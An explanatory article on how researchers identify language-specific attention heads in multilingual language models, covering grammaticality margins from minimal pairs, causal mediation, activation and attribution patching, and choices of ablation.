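# Locating language-specific attention heads in large language models with ablation and causal mediation

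## What is an attention head, and when is it specific to a language?

A multilingual language model is one neural network that processes and produces text in many languages. German and Hindi pass through the same weights, and developers do not usually reserve part of the network for either. Training may still cause some parts to specialize in particular languages. One place researchers look for this is the attention heads, which are small units that carry information from one position in a text to another. Researchers switch off chosen heads and measure in which languages the model performs worse.

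Languages differ in their grammar, so it is not obvious in advance whether a model will use the same components for all of them. Spanish verbs change with the person and number of the subject, English verbs do so only in the third person singular, and Chinese verbs do not change at all. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, explain that if languages share components, findings about a model's internals, interventions on them and alignment methods may carry over from one language to others. If each language has its own components, work done in English may fail in other languages. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, has a more practical motive and asks whether a company that needs only a few languages could delete the heads that serve the rest.

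In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads of two open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Cohere's Aya-23-8B, by their influence on translation. They removed the top heads, then tested the models' grammar in English, Spanish, German, French, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew.

### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of this process that most later work on heads relies on.

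First, an embedding step turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of a running state, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Each position in the text has its own state, which goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both take the current state as input and add their output to it. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the state at the final position into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

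Because the parts only ever add, the final state at position $i$ is a plain sum:

$$x_i^{\text{final}} = x_i^{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\ell}\Big(\sum_{h} a_{\ell,h,i} + f_{\ell,i}\Big)$$

where $a_{\ell,h,i}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ and $f_{\ell,i}$ that of the feed-forward part.

Take the beginning "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are" and not "is", but the model makes its prediction at the position of "cabinet", a singular noun. The plural has to come from "keys", three words earlier, and only attention heads can bring it there. A head does this in four steps:

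1. It multiplies the state at every available position $j$ by a matrix to get a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$. This is the information on offer.
2. It computes attention weights $A_{ij}$, which set how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. They come from comparing a "query" vector at $i$ with a "key" vector at $j$, and they sum to one over the current and earlier positions.
3. It forms the weighted mixture $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
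4. It multiplies the mixture by an output matrix, $a_i = W_O r_i$, and adds the result to the running state.

Within one layer, the heads run in parallel and none depends on another's output, so removing a head removes exactly one term from the sum. But heads in later layers compute their queries, keys and values from a state that would have included that term, so their outputs change too. Layer normalization, a rescaling step at the start of each layer, also makes the effect of any one term depend on the size of all the others. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out for simplicity. In some newer models, such as Llama-3, groups of heads share their keys and values. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Focusing on Language* that each head still keeps its own queries, so one can tell the heads apart.

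Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, 1,024 in all, and Liu and colleagues give the same total for Aya-23-8B. Brinton and colleagues remove ten heads at a time, about 1% of the total. This leaves every feed-forward part in place, so an experiment on heads could miss German verb endings altogether if the model stored them there.

### Putting a number on grammar

Researchers can test a model's knowledge of grammar with the probabilities it already computes. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, advise against asking the model directly whether a sentence is grammatical, because a correct answer also requires the model to have learned what the word "grammatical" means, and because the method underestimates what models can do. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens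 before it. Researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

Probability is not grammaticality, though. Hu and colleagues split the probability of a sentence $s$ into two sources, the message $m$ that somebody wanted to express and whether they expressed it correctly ($g=1$) or with an error ($g=0$):

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

A language model can give a grammatical sentence a low probability because its message is unlikely. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. No probability cut-off can therefore separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in cases like this.

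The remedy is to compare the two sentences of a minimal pair, which consists of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differs by a single error and most likely carries the same message, such as "The boys walk" and "The boys walks". Most of the difference in probability between them is due to grammar because the message stays roughly constant, although any change of wording shifts it a little.

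The grammaticality margin averages this difference over $N$ pairs, with $s^+$ for the grammatical sentence and $s^-$ for its twin:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\ln P(s_n^{+}) - \ln P(s_n^{-})\big]$$

For example, suppose a model assigns a log-probability of −20 to "The boys walk" and −26 to "The boys walks". The margin for this pair is 6, so the model gives the grammatical sentence $e^6$, or about 400, times the probability of the ungrammatical one.

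Brinton and colleagues take their pairs from *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025), a test set of 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages. All the pairs test agreement between a subject and its verb or participle in number, person or gender. A program made them from existing collections of annotated sentences and word forms by swapping one inflected form for another. The swap doesn't produce an error if the language allows both forms. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject can take a singular verb, and in the annotated sentences it does so 84% of the time when the subject comes first, compared with 1% in Dutch. The program therefore checks how regularly each kind of agreement occurs in a language and discards the kinds that are too irregular, so the Turkish pairs do not test quite the same thing as the Dutch ones.

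The simplest score on such a test is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Accuracy is now almost uninformative for well-resourced languages. In Brinton and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B scores 99.35% on English, 98.70% on French and 97.91% on German. Scores are lower for rarer languages, and Jumelet and colleagues found that the 8B Llama 3 model averaged 77.2% on the rarest 60% of their languages. In the invented example, damage that shrank the margin from 6 to 2 would not change accuracy, because the grammatical sentence would still be about seven times as probable. Brinton and colleagues use the margin because it captures such changes, though it can fall without the model making any new mistakes.

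Margins also can't be compared directly across languages. Llama's average margin is 5.23 in English (odds of nearly 200 to 1) and 11.49 in Hebrew (nearly 100,000 to 1), but that doesn't mean Llama is better at Hebrew. The gap is probably due in part to the mix of pairs. Jumelet and colleagues found that margins are larger for person agreement, and smaller when the correct verb form splits into more tokens than the incorrect one. The share of person-agreement pairs and the way verbs split into tokens both vary by language.

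Agreement is also one of the easier parts of grammar. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the test "fairly simple" because small models with 125 million parameters average 95.8% on its European languages. A newer test, *BLiMPPI* (2026), covers polarity items, words like "ever" that need a negation or a similar context. On Greek, an 8B Llama model gets 97.9% of the agreement pairs right but only 79.3% of the polarity pairs. There are only 87 polarity pairs, but the gap is large enough that agreement scores should not be treated as a measure of grammar as a whole.

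### What "specific" has to mean

Removing ten heads might lower the German margin more than the French one even if those heads are not specific to German. German might be more fragile, so that removing any ten heads would lower its margin more. The comparison has to account for this.

Write $H_A(S)$ for the harm to language $A$ from removing a set of heads $S$, that is, the margin before minus the margin after. Let $R$ be a random set of the same size, and $\overline{H}_A(R)$ the average harm over many such sets. The specificity of $S$ for language $A$ over language $B$ is then a difference of differences:

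$$D_{A,B}(S) = \big[H_A(S) - H_B(S)\big] - \big[\overline{H}_A(R) - \overline{H}_B(R)\big]$$

The figures in this table are invented:

| Heads removed | Fall in German margin | Fall in French margin | German minus French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chosen heads | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Ten random heads, on average | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Chosen minus random | 0.25 | 0.15 | **0.10** |

Two thirds of the apparent preference for German also appeared with random heads. Whether the remaining 0.10 is more than chance depends on how much the random sets differ from one another.

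In the bottom row, removing the chosen heads also harms French by 0.15 more than removing random heads does, so the chosen heads matter for both languages, but more for German. A head is language-specific if removing it harms one language clearly more than others, beyond the effect of removing the same number of random heads. A head is language-general if removing it harms all or most of the tested languages, again more than removing random heads does. Many heads will fit neither description well, and a set of heads can be partly language-specific and partly language-general.

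Masking attention heads can harm some languages more than others even when the heads are chosen at random. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), masking random heads in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores on a mathematics test by 6.0 percentage points in English and 34.0 in Swahili. Masking "retrieval heads", which fetch relevant material from earlier in the prompt, lowered scores by 52.4 points in English and 44.0 in Swahili. These losses are similar, but subtracting the losses from random masking leaves 46.4 points in English and 10.0 in Swahili, which suggests that retrieval heads matter much more for English. That difference may not be real, because the Swahili score fell from 48.0% to 4.0% and could hardly have fallen further, which the subtraction does not correct for.

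Some researchers use the term less strictly. Liu and colleagues take the 2% of heads with the highest importance scores for each language, leave out those that score highly in every language, and call the rest language-specific. Any ranking has a top 2%, whether or not specialised heads exist, so their claim depends mainly on the ablations they ran afterwards, with random heads for comparison. Naufil describes language-specific heads more loosely, as heads tuned to the patterns of one language, and sorts them by whether masking one changes the answers in English, in Hindi or in both. His evidence is weak. He masked 384 heads one at a time and scored each on 500 questions per language, with another language model as judge, and with that many heads some will look specific by chance. A head can be called specific only relative to the languages tested. Naufil rightly notes that the heads that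 affected neither language, which he labels "miscellaneous", might serve Japanese, which he did not test.

### Language identity, grammar and fluency

Removing certain heads can make a model's Spanish worse in different ways. The model may drift into English halfway through, which is a failure of language identity. It may still produce Spanish but with the wrong verb endings, which is a failure of grammar. Or its output may become repetitive and incoherent, as it would in any language, which is a failure of general fluency. Papers on "language heads" do not always distinguish these failures.

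Which language a model writes in seems to be partly separate from how well it writes that language. Multilingual models often answer in English when the text they are given is in another language. Liu and colleagues weakened the heads they had identified as English while models summarised news articles, and the output returned to the language of the article with little loss in the quality of the summaries. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, gives a similar account of the wider literature: language-specific components mostly govern language identity and surface form, and interventions on them sometimes change the language without improving performance on the task.

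The choice of measure therefore matters a good deal. Liu and colleagues test their language-specific heads with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity rises when a text becomes less probable under the model, so any of the three failures will raise it. Brinton and colleagues list perplexity as a measure of fluency, the MultiBLiMP margin as a measure of grammar, and a multiple-choice exam as a measure of world knowledge. The three are far from interchangeable. When Brinton and colleagues used each in turn to predict how well Llama translates between 18 languages, perplexity accounted for about 5% of the variance, the margin for 32% and the exam for 74%.

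The margin is useful for studying grammar because most of any shift in probability from Spanish towards English should cancel in the subtraction. Both sentences of a Spanish pair are in Spanish, so an ablation that causes such a shift should lower the probability of both by a similar amount. Ablating a head that mainly keeps the output in Spanish could therefore raise Spanish perplexity a good deal while barely changing the Spanish margin.

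## How is the influence of a single head measured?

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so researchers who want to remove ten must first decide which ones. Most rank the heads with causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that bypasses it. Judea Pearl published the standard definitions in 2001. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied them to language models, with attention heads among the intermediate steps.

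### Total, direct and indirect effects

Changing "The key to the cabinet" to the earlier example, "The keys to the cabinet", raises the output measure $Y$, which is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Part of this increase comes from the change in one particular head's output, and the rest comes through the other heads and the running state.

Separating the two parts takes an intervention: the researcher runs the model on one prompt but gives the head the output it has on the other. Two prompts and two head outputs make four combinations. These values of $Y$ are invented:

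| Prompt | Head's output as on "keys" | Head's output as on "key" |
|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| "The key to the cabinet" | −2.5 | −3.0 |

Write $x$ for the plural prompt, $x'$ for the singular one, and $Y(x, h(x'))$ for the result when the model reads $x$ but the head has its output from $x'$. Then:

$$\text{total effect} = Y(x,h(x)) - Y(x',h(x')) = 3.0 - (-3.0) = 6.0$$

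$$\text{direct effect} = Y(x,h(x')) - Y(x',h(x')) = 1.0 - (-3.0) = 4.0$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(x,h(x)) - Y(x,h(x')) = 3.0 - 1.0 = 2.0$$

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. But we could equally switch the head while the model processes the singular prompt, which gives an indirect effect of only $-2.5 - (-3.0) = 0.5$. This is Pearl's original version, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, while most current work on transformers uses the version that gives 2.0. The difference of 1.5 is an interaction, meaning that in this example the head contributes more when the rest of the model is also processing a plural.

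Vig and colleagues assumed that there was no interaction, and the two versions of the measure did come out nearly equal on their gender-bias prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attributed this to the prompts, which differed only in a pronoun ("she" or "he"). They proved that the interaction is small when the two prompts have similar effects inside the model, then ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small using both versions. The order hardly changed for prompts that differed in one singular or plural word, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The correlation fell to about 0.51 on a name-completion task in which the second prompt contained entirely different names, and to 0.15 on the same task in the larger GPT-2 medium. Even on gender-bias prompts it was only 0.60, so the assumption Vig and colleagues made in 2020 now looks less safe.

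A head's indirect effect depends on the pair of prompts and the direction of the switch between them. The direction barely matters for subject-verb agreement, but it may well matter for translation, where researchers swap a whole sentence.

### Patching a head, step by step

The practical procedure is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

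1. Run the model on a "clean" prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on a contrasting "corrupted" prompt and record the output measure.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one head's output with the stored value, and record the measure again.

The head's indirect effect is the difference between the last two runs, and the third run has to be repeated for every head. Patching can also go the other way, with corrupted values put into the clean run. In the table above, the three steps as listed give 0.5, and the reverse direction gives 2.0.

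Zhang and Nanda tested how much the details of patching matter on a task that other researchers had already analysed by hand. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small has three known "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", patching missed most of these heads. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, nearly every variant of the method found all three. This is because patching can only trace information that differs between the original and corrupted prompts, so a head whose output is the same on both scores zero however much the model depends on it.

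A head's measured influence also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Some researchers add random noise to a word's embedding, while others swap the word for a similar one. On normal prompts, the name mover heads placed 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they split it almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), and patching earlier heads did not fully restore the normal pattern. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that did not occur in training, so they recommend swapping words.

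They also advise against using the probability of the correct answer as the output measure. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the correct name less likely. After corruption, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03 on average, and one of the two went undetected. Measuring the difference between the scores of the two names, which has no such floor, revealed both heads. This difference also cancels the contribution of any head that raises all names equally, much as a grammaticality margin cancels what the two sentences of a minimal pair have in common.

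### From one word to a whole translation

These experiments score a single next word, but a translation is a sentence. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, extended patching to long responses. One of their tasks was to make a model answer in verse. They collected the model's answer to a prompt asking for prose, $r_{\text{orig}}$, and its answer to the same question with a request for verse, $r_{\text{con}}$. Then they ran the prose prompt with one head patched from the verse prompt, and scored the head by

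$$\log \pi(r_{\text{con}} \mid p_{\text{orig}}, z \leftarrow z_{\text{con}}) - \log \pi(r_{\text{orig}} \mid p_{\text{orig}}, z \leftarrow z_{\text{con}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for a whole response, $p$ is a prompt, and $z$ is the head's output. The formula does not subtract the result of an unpatched run. That result is the same for every head, so subtracting it would not change the ranking.

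Brinton and colleagues adapted the method to translation by keeping the response fixed and changing the prompt. Their prompt contains two example translations, then a new source sentence, then the name of the target language and a colon. The response $r$ is a human translation from FLORES, a collection of the same sentences in many languages. In $p_{\text{orig}}$ the last source sentence is the one that $r$ translates, and in $p_{\text{cf}}$ it is an unrelated sentence. The model's preference for the right pairing is

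$$M = \log \pi(r \mid p_{\text{orig}}) - \log \pi(r \mid p_{\text{cf}})$$

If a German sentence has a log-probability of −20 after its English original and −65 after an unrelated English sentence, $M$ is 45. The German sentence $r$ is kept fixed because two different German sentences would also differ in length and in how ordinary they are, and either difference could obscure the effect of a head.

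The indirect effect of a head is the change in $M$ when its output moves from its value on the unrelated source to its value on the matching source:

$$\text{IE}(z) = M(z_{\text{orig}}) - M(z_{\text{cf}})$$

If the patch changes only the run on the matching source, as the description suggests, the second term of $M$ is constant and cancels. The indirect effect is then the drop in the correct translation's log-probability when this head's output is replaced with its output on a different input. In the example, a fall from −20 to −21 would be an indirect effect of 1. The effect is positive if the head makes the correct translation more likely and negative if it makes it less likely.

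Because both prompts ask for the same target language, a head that only carries the instruction to write German has nearly the same output on both and scores near zero. The method therefore finds heads that carry the content of the source sentence. It could easily miss German-specific heads that keep the output in German or choose German verb endings in general.

Brinton and colleagues also patched only one position, the colon just before the translation begins, which they call the last source position. They acknowledge that this misses work done at earlier positions. It also misses much of what happens later. When the model is halfway through a German sentence and is producing a verb ending, heads at that point can attend directly to the source sentence and the German subject. A patch at the colon affects their outputs only through the information they take from that position.

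### Replacing the patch with a gradient

Brinton and colleagues scored the heads on translation between the eight languages of their grammar tests, using 100 examples for each of the 56 ordered source-target pairs. They used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the heads from two ordinary runs and one backward pass per example. Exact patching would need a separate run for each of Llama's 1,024 heads on each of the 5,600 examples, or about 5.7 million runs.

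The backward pass computes the gradient of $M$, that is, how fast $M$ would change with a tiny change in each number of a head's output. If $M$ changed at that same rate all the way from $z_{\text{orig}}$ to $z_{\text{cf}}$, its value at the far end would be

$$M(z_{\text{cf}}) \approx M(z_{\text{orig}}) + \nabla_z M\big|_{z_{\text{orig}}} \cdot (z_{\text{cf}} - z_{\text{orig}})$$

and rearranging gives the estimate:

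$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(z) = \nabla_z M\big|_{z_{\text{orig}}} \cdot (z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{cf}})$$

A head can get a high score for reasons unrelated to translation, because changing the source sentence changes many things at once, some of which may alter the probability of any German sentence. Brinton and colleagues therefore computed the same scores under three control prompts. In the cross-language null control, neither source sentence matches $r$. In the same-language control, the "translation" is a copy of the source. In the same-language null control, all three sentences are in one language and none of them match. The table gives the average magnitude of the estimated effect for the leading head in each model.

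| Condition | Llama, layer 13, head 18 | Aya, layer 15, head 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1.076 | 0.867 |
| Cross-language null | 0.204 | 0.224 |
| Same-language copy | 0.137 | 0.179 |
| Same-language null | 0.045 | 0.057 |

An effect of 1.076 is roughly a threefold change in the probability of the whole translation, which is large for one head at one position. About a fifth of that effect also appears when there is no correct translation.

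In Llama, the average effect across all heads is 3.0 times as large in the translation condition as in the cross-language null control. For the top ten heads, it is 5.2 times as large. The ratios for Aya are 2.5 and 4.3. The ratio for all heads is more trustworthy. Brinton and colleagues' list of Llama's top ten, which reproduces the 5.2, ranks heads by the gap between translation and the null control. Choosing heads for a large gap and then measuring that gap on the same data inflates the ratio.

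### The same heads in all 56 directions

The scores are similar across language pairs. Of the ten leading heads in Llama, nine are among the top 30 in all 56 translation directions, and the tenth is in 55. In Aya, seven of the ten are in all 56, and the least widespread is in 50. Thirty heads are about 3% of the total, so chance can't explain this overlap. The signs of the heads' effects are also consistent, so a head that favours the correct translation from English to Turkish almost always favours it from Hebrew to French. The leading heads are close together, in layers 13 and 14 of Llama and 15 to 20 of Aya, and have much larger effects than the rest. In the median direction, the strongest head in Llama has 116 times the effect of the median head.

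Hindi and Hebrew fit the pattern less well. Their scores differ more from those of the other languages, and the leading head stands out least in translation into these two. Brinton and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes between languages because the model starts with different probabilities in each. The weaker fit could therefore reflect how well Llama handles Hindi and Hebrew more than a difference in mechanism.

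This is good evidence that the model uses many of the same heads to bring the content of a source sentence to the point where translation starts, but much weaker evidence against language-specific heads. Averaging over 56 directions favours heads that matter in all of them. A head that mattered only for writing Hindi could affect only seven directions, so its average effect would be an eighth of its effect in those seven. The 56 directions are also not independent tests, because they share eight languages, one prompt layout and one patched position.

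Brinton and colleagues rank the heads separately for each target language to choose the sets they later remove. For Turkish, for example, they average each head's signed scores over the seven directions into Turkish, then take the ten most positive heads as POS-10 and the ten most negative as NEG-10. A head that serves only Turkish would have a fair chance of entering these sets if it carries source content and the gradient estimate does not miss it.

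### How wrong the gradient can be

Attribution patching approximates a curve with a straight line, so its estimate depends on where the slope is taken. Suppose a head's output is a single number $z$, which goes from 0 on the unrelated source to 3 on the matching one. Let $M = \tanh(z)$, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. The true effect is $\tanh(3) - \tanh(0) = 0.995$. At $z = 3$ the slope is about 0.01, so the estimate is $0.01 \times 3 = 0.03$, more than thirty times too small. At $z = 0$ the slope is 1, so the estimate is 3, about three times too large.

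Brinton and colleagues take the gradient at the matching source, which is $z = 3$ in this example. There is reason to expect flat stretches at that end, because the log-probability of a token rises with the token's own score at a rate of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If the model gives the next word a probability of 99%, the rate is 0.01, and every head that helped raise the probability that high gets a small gradient, even though removing one of those heads might still do real damage.

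This complicates the same-language control, because copying a sentence is easy and a model that has just seen two examples of copying is probably close to certain of most words. The low score of layer 13, head 18 in that control (0.137) could mean that the head does little for copying or that the curve is flat there. Exact patching of that head would show which explanation is right.

How large are the errors in practice? Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimates with exact patching in several models, including the Llama-3.1-8B that Brinton and colleagues use. They took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error on them as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that takes curvature into account. If $\delta$ is the change in a component's activation, the error of the straight-line estimate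 is

$$\text{true effect} - \text{estimate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$, the Hessian, describes how the gradient itself changes. One extra backward pass is enough to compute the first term. In the tanh example, adding this term at $z = 3$ raises the estimate only from 0.03 to 0.12, because the curvature is also small on the flat part. For cases like this, Zhang and Wang divide the path into several steps and correct each one. Their results for Llama were:

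| Task | Gradient only | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Choosing a later year | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

None of these tasks is translation, and in each the two prompts differ by only a word or so. Brinton and colleagues replace a whole sentence, which probably changes the activations more and lets the curve depart further from a straight line. An error of 20% would still leave a head with a hundred times the median influence far above the median, but an error of 50% could reorder much of the top ten.

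Errors in the estimate can also cause a head to be missed. In GPT-2 small, one head that helps to detect repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, traced such misses to two causes. The first is saturated attention. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a tiny change in its queries or keys has almost no effect, though a large change would. For such heads, they recompute the attention weights exactly. The second cause is cancellation. If a component helps by one route and hurts by another, its total effect is a small difference between two large numbers, and a modest error in either can bring the estimate close to zero. They block random parts of the backward pass so that the two routes do not always cancel.

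Integrated gradients account for curvature by averaging the gradient over points between the two activations. In the tanh example, the slopes at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are 0.786, 0.181 and 0.027. Each covers a step of length 1, so the estimate is their sum, 0.994, which is almost exactly right. Zhang and Wang estimate that doing this separately for each head in an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 25 GPU-days per task. Faster versions move the input gradually from one prompt to the other and compute the gradients for all components at each step, but they follow a different path from the one that patching a single head would take.

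Despite these errors, gradient-based rankings have been fairly reliable. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that a gradient method identified circuits better than ACDC, an automated search that uses exact patching, which the gradient method approximates. The result surprised them, and they still recommend running ACDC afterward on what the gradient method selects.

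### Averaging removes some errors and keeps others

Averaging over 100 examples per direction can reduce errors that vary randomly between prompts, but not errors that recur across them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the estimate for a given component tends to err the same way across prompts of the same task. They corrected for this by patching a few prompts exactly, calculating each component's typical error, and subtracting it from the average estimate. On a fact-recall task, this cut the error of the averages for attention heads by 75% to 79%.

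Given this finding, agreement across the 56 directions shows that the estimates are stable, but not that they are accurate. The directions share a task, a prompt layout and a patched position, so if the gradient underestimates a head's influence from English to German, it may well do so from Arabic to French too.

The random part of the error shrinks with more examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this error for the connections between components in GPT-2 small. Even with exact patching, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was about half its mean. With gradient estimates, it was often larger than the mean. When they resampled the data and repeated the analysis, two of the resulting circuits shared on average 56% of the connections found in either, across three models and three tasks. Changing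 the type of gradient estimate could reduce the overlap below 10%.

Averaging a head's score over many examples should make it steadier. If the examples are independent and the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over the 700 examples for one target language has a standard error of about 4% of the mean. That leaves no doubt about layer 13, head 18, but the last few heads in Llama's top ten have average effects of 0.519, 0.513 and 0.499, and gaps of 1% to 3% are too small to resolve. Another sample of sentences would probably replace a few members of each POS-10 set and keep the rest.

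Exact patching of the 50 highest-scoring heads on all 5,600 examples would partly check the estimates. It would take 280,000 runs, a twentieth of the number needed for every head. For the heads below the cut-off, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups and using the results to put an upper bound on any missed effect. This second check matters more in a search for language-specific heads, because a head that the estimate misses is never tested by ablation.

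To test their selection, Brinton and colleagues ablated the POS-10 heads. This lowered BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one, in all eight target languages and both models, by roughly twice as much as ablating random heads from the same layers. The estimates therefore pick out heads that matter for translation, but on grammar, ablating these heads did about as much harm as ablating random ones.

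## What does replacing a head's output with its mean remove?

To remove an attention head, researchers replace the output it adds to the residual stream. Brinton and colleagues use the head's average output as the replacement. Others use zeros or the head's output on a different prompt. The choice affects how much damage the ablation does and can determine whether a head looks specific to one language.

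### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Write $h(x)$ for a head's output on prompt $x$, and $\mu$ for its average over some set of prompts $D$. Any output is then the sum of a constant part and a part that depends on the prompt:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x), \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[h(x')]$$

The three common types of ablation make these replacements:

$$\text{zero: } h(x) \to 0 \qquad \text{mean: } h(x) \to \mu \qquad \text{resample: } h(x) \to h(x') = \mu + \delta(x')$$

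where $x'$ is a random prompt from $D$. Zero ablation destroys both parts. Mean ablation keeps $\mu$, which holds whatever is constant over the prompts in $D$, and destroys $\delta(x)$, which holds whatever varies between them. Resample ablation also keeps $\mu$, but it puts another prompt's deviation in place of the right one. Suppose a head carries the number of the subject to the verb, and half the subjects in $D$ are plural. After mean ablation, later layers receive a value halfway between singular and plural. After resample ablation, they receive the wrong number about half the time, so some of the damage comes from false information.

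Zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, came before mean ablation. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel and others introduced it for heads in 2019, when they switched off BERT's 144 heads and found that most contributed little. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried it on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small and got noisy results. They suggested that later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset. Zeroing the head would then disturb those components even if the head carried nothing relevant to the prompt.

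Wang and colleagues switched to mean ablation, so they had to choose which sentences to average over. On their test sentences, a name mover head always outputs a name, and only the identity of the name varies. The mean removes the identity but keeps the fact that the output is a name. Every test sentence also repeats one of its names, and the model needs that fact for the task. An average over the test sentences would have kept it, so they averaged over sentences with three different names instead. They also took a separate average for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

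Any of these methods can give wrong results if the code ablates a head at the wrong point in the layer. In most code, a layer joins the mixtures $r_i$ of all its heads end to end and multiplies the result by one large output matrix. Before the multiplication, each head has its own block of numbers. Afterwards, every number contains contributions from all the heads, so zeroing a block removes a little of each head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares ablation before and after the multiplication on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. The heads' measured effects in the two cases were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

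### The choice of prompts decides what counts as constant

A hypothetical head outputs a single number. In German it outputs 9 for a plural subject and 7 for a singular one, and in French it outputs 3 and 1. Its average output is 8 in German and 2 in French. In both languages, the output is 1 above the language's average for a plural subject and 1 below it for a singular one.

The average squared change that an ablation makes to the output in language $L$ splits into two terms:

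$$\mathbb{E}_L\big[(h-a)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_L\big[(h-\mu_L)^2\big] + (\mu_L - a)^2$$

Here $a$ is the replacement and $\mu_L$ is the head's average in that language. The first term is the loss of number information, which equals 1 in both languages for any replacement. The second term is an offset unrelated to number.

| Replacement | Squared change in German | Squared change in French |
|---|---|---|
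| The language's own mean (8 or 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Mean over both languages (5) | 10 | 10 |
| Zero | 65 | 5 |

By this measure, zero ablation changes the head's German output thirteen times as much as its French output, so the head looks far more specific to German than it is. The squared change is only a rough guide to damage, since some changes don't affect later layers. But if later layers do react to the offset, a researcher who used zero ablation might well report a German-specific head.

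The pooled mean of 5 lies midway between the German and French means only because the set contains as many German prompts as French ones. With three French prompts for every German one, the pooled mean would be 3.5, and the squared changes would be 21.25 in German and 3.25 in French. The language with fewer prompts would seem to depend more on the head.

Averaging within each language avoids this and is the better choice for a study of grammar, but it cannot detect a head that affects German only through a constant output. If a head output 8 on every German sentence and this kept the model writing German, replacing its output with the German mean would change nothing. Replacing it with the pooled mean would expose the head. Comparing the two ablations would help separate a head's role in grammar from its role in language identity.

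An average over languages can also preserve what the inputs have in common. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, averaged a model's internal representations of one concept across several languages and patched the average into the model while it translated a word. The model translated the concept better than before. They patched whole representations rather than single heads, but the same principle applies. The average kept the concept because the concept was constant over the set while the language varied. An average over unrelated sentences would not keep a concept in this way, because the sentences don't share one.

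### Translation averages on grammar sentences

Brinton and colleagues replaced each head's output with "its average activation over the translation prompts at all token positions". This could mean one average for all positions or a separate average for each. It is also unclear whether the average for German covers only translation into German or all 56 directions. They do not say which averages they used when they ran the same ablations on the MultiBLiMP sentences, and their paper does not link to code that would clarify this. The simplest reading is that they computed one average per head for translation and reused it for grammar.

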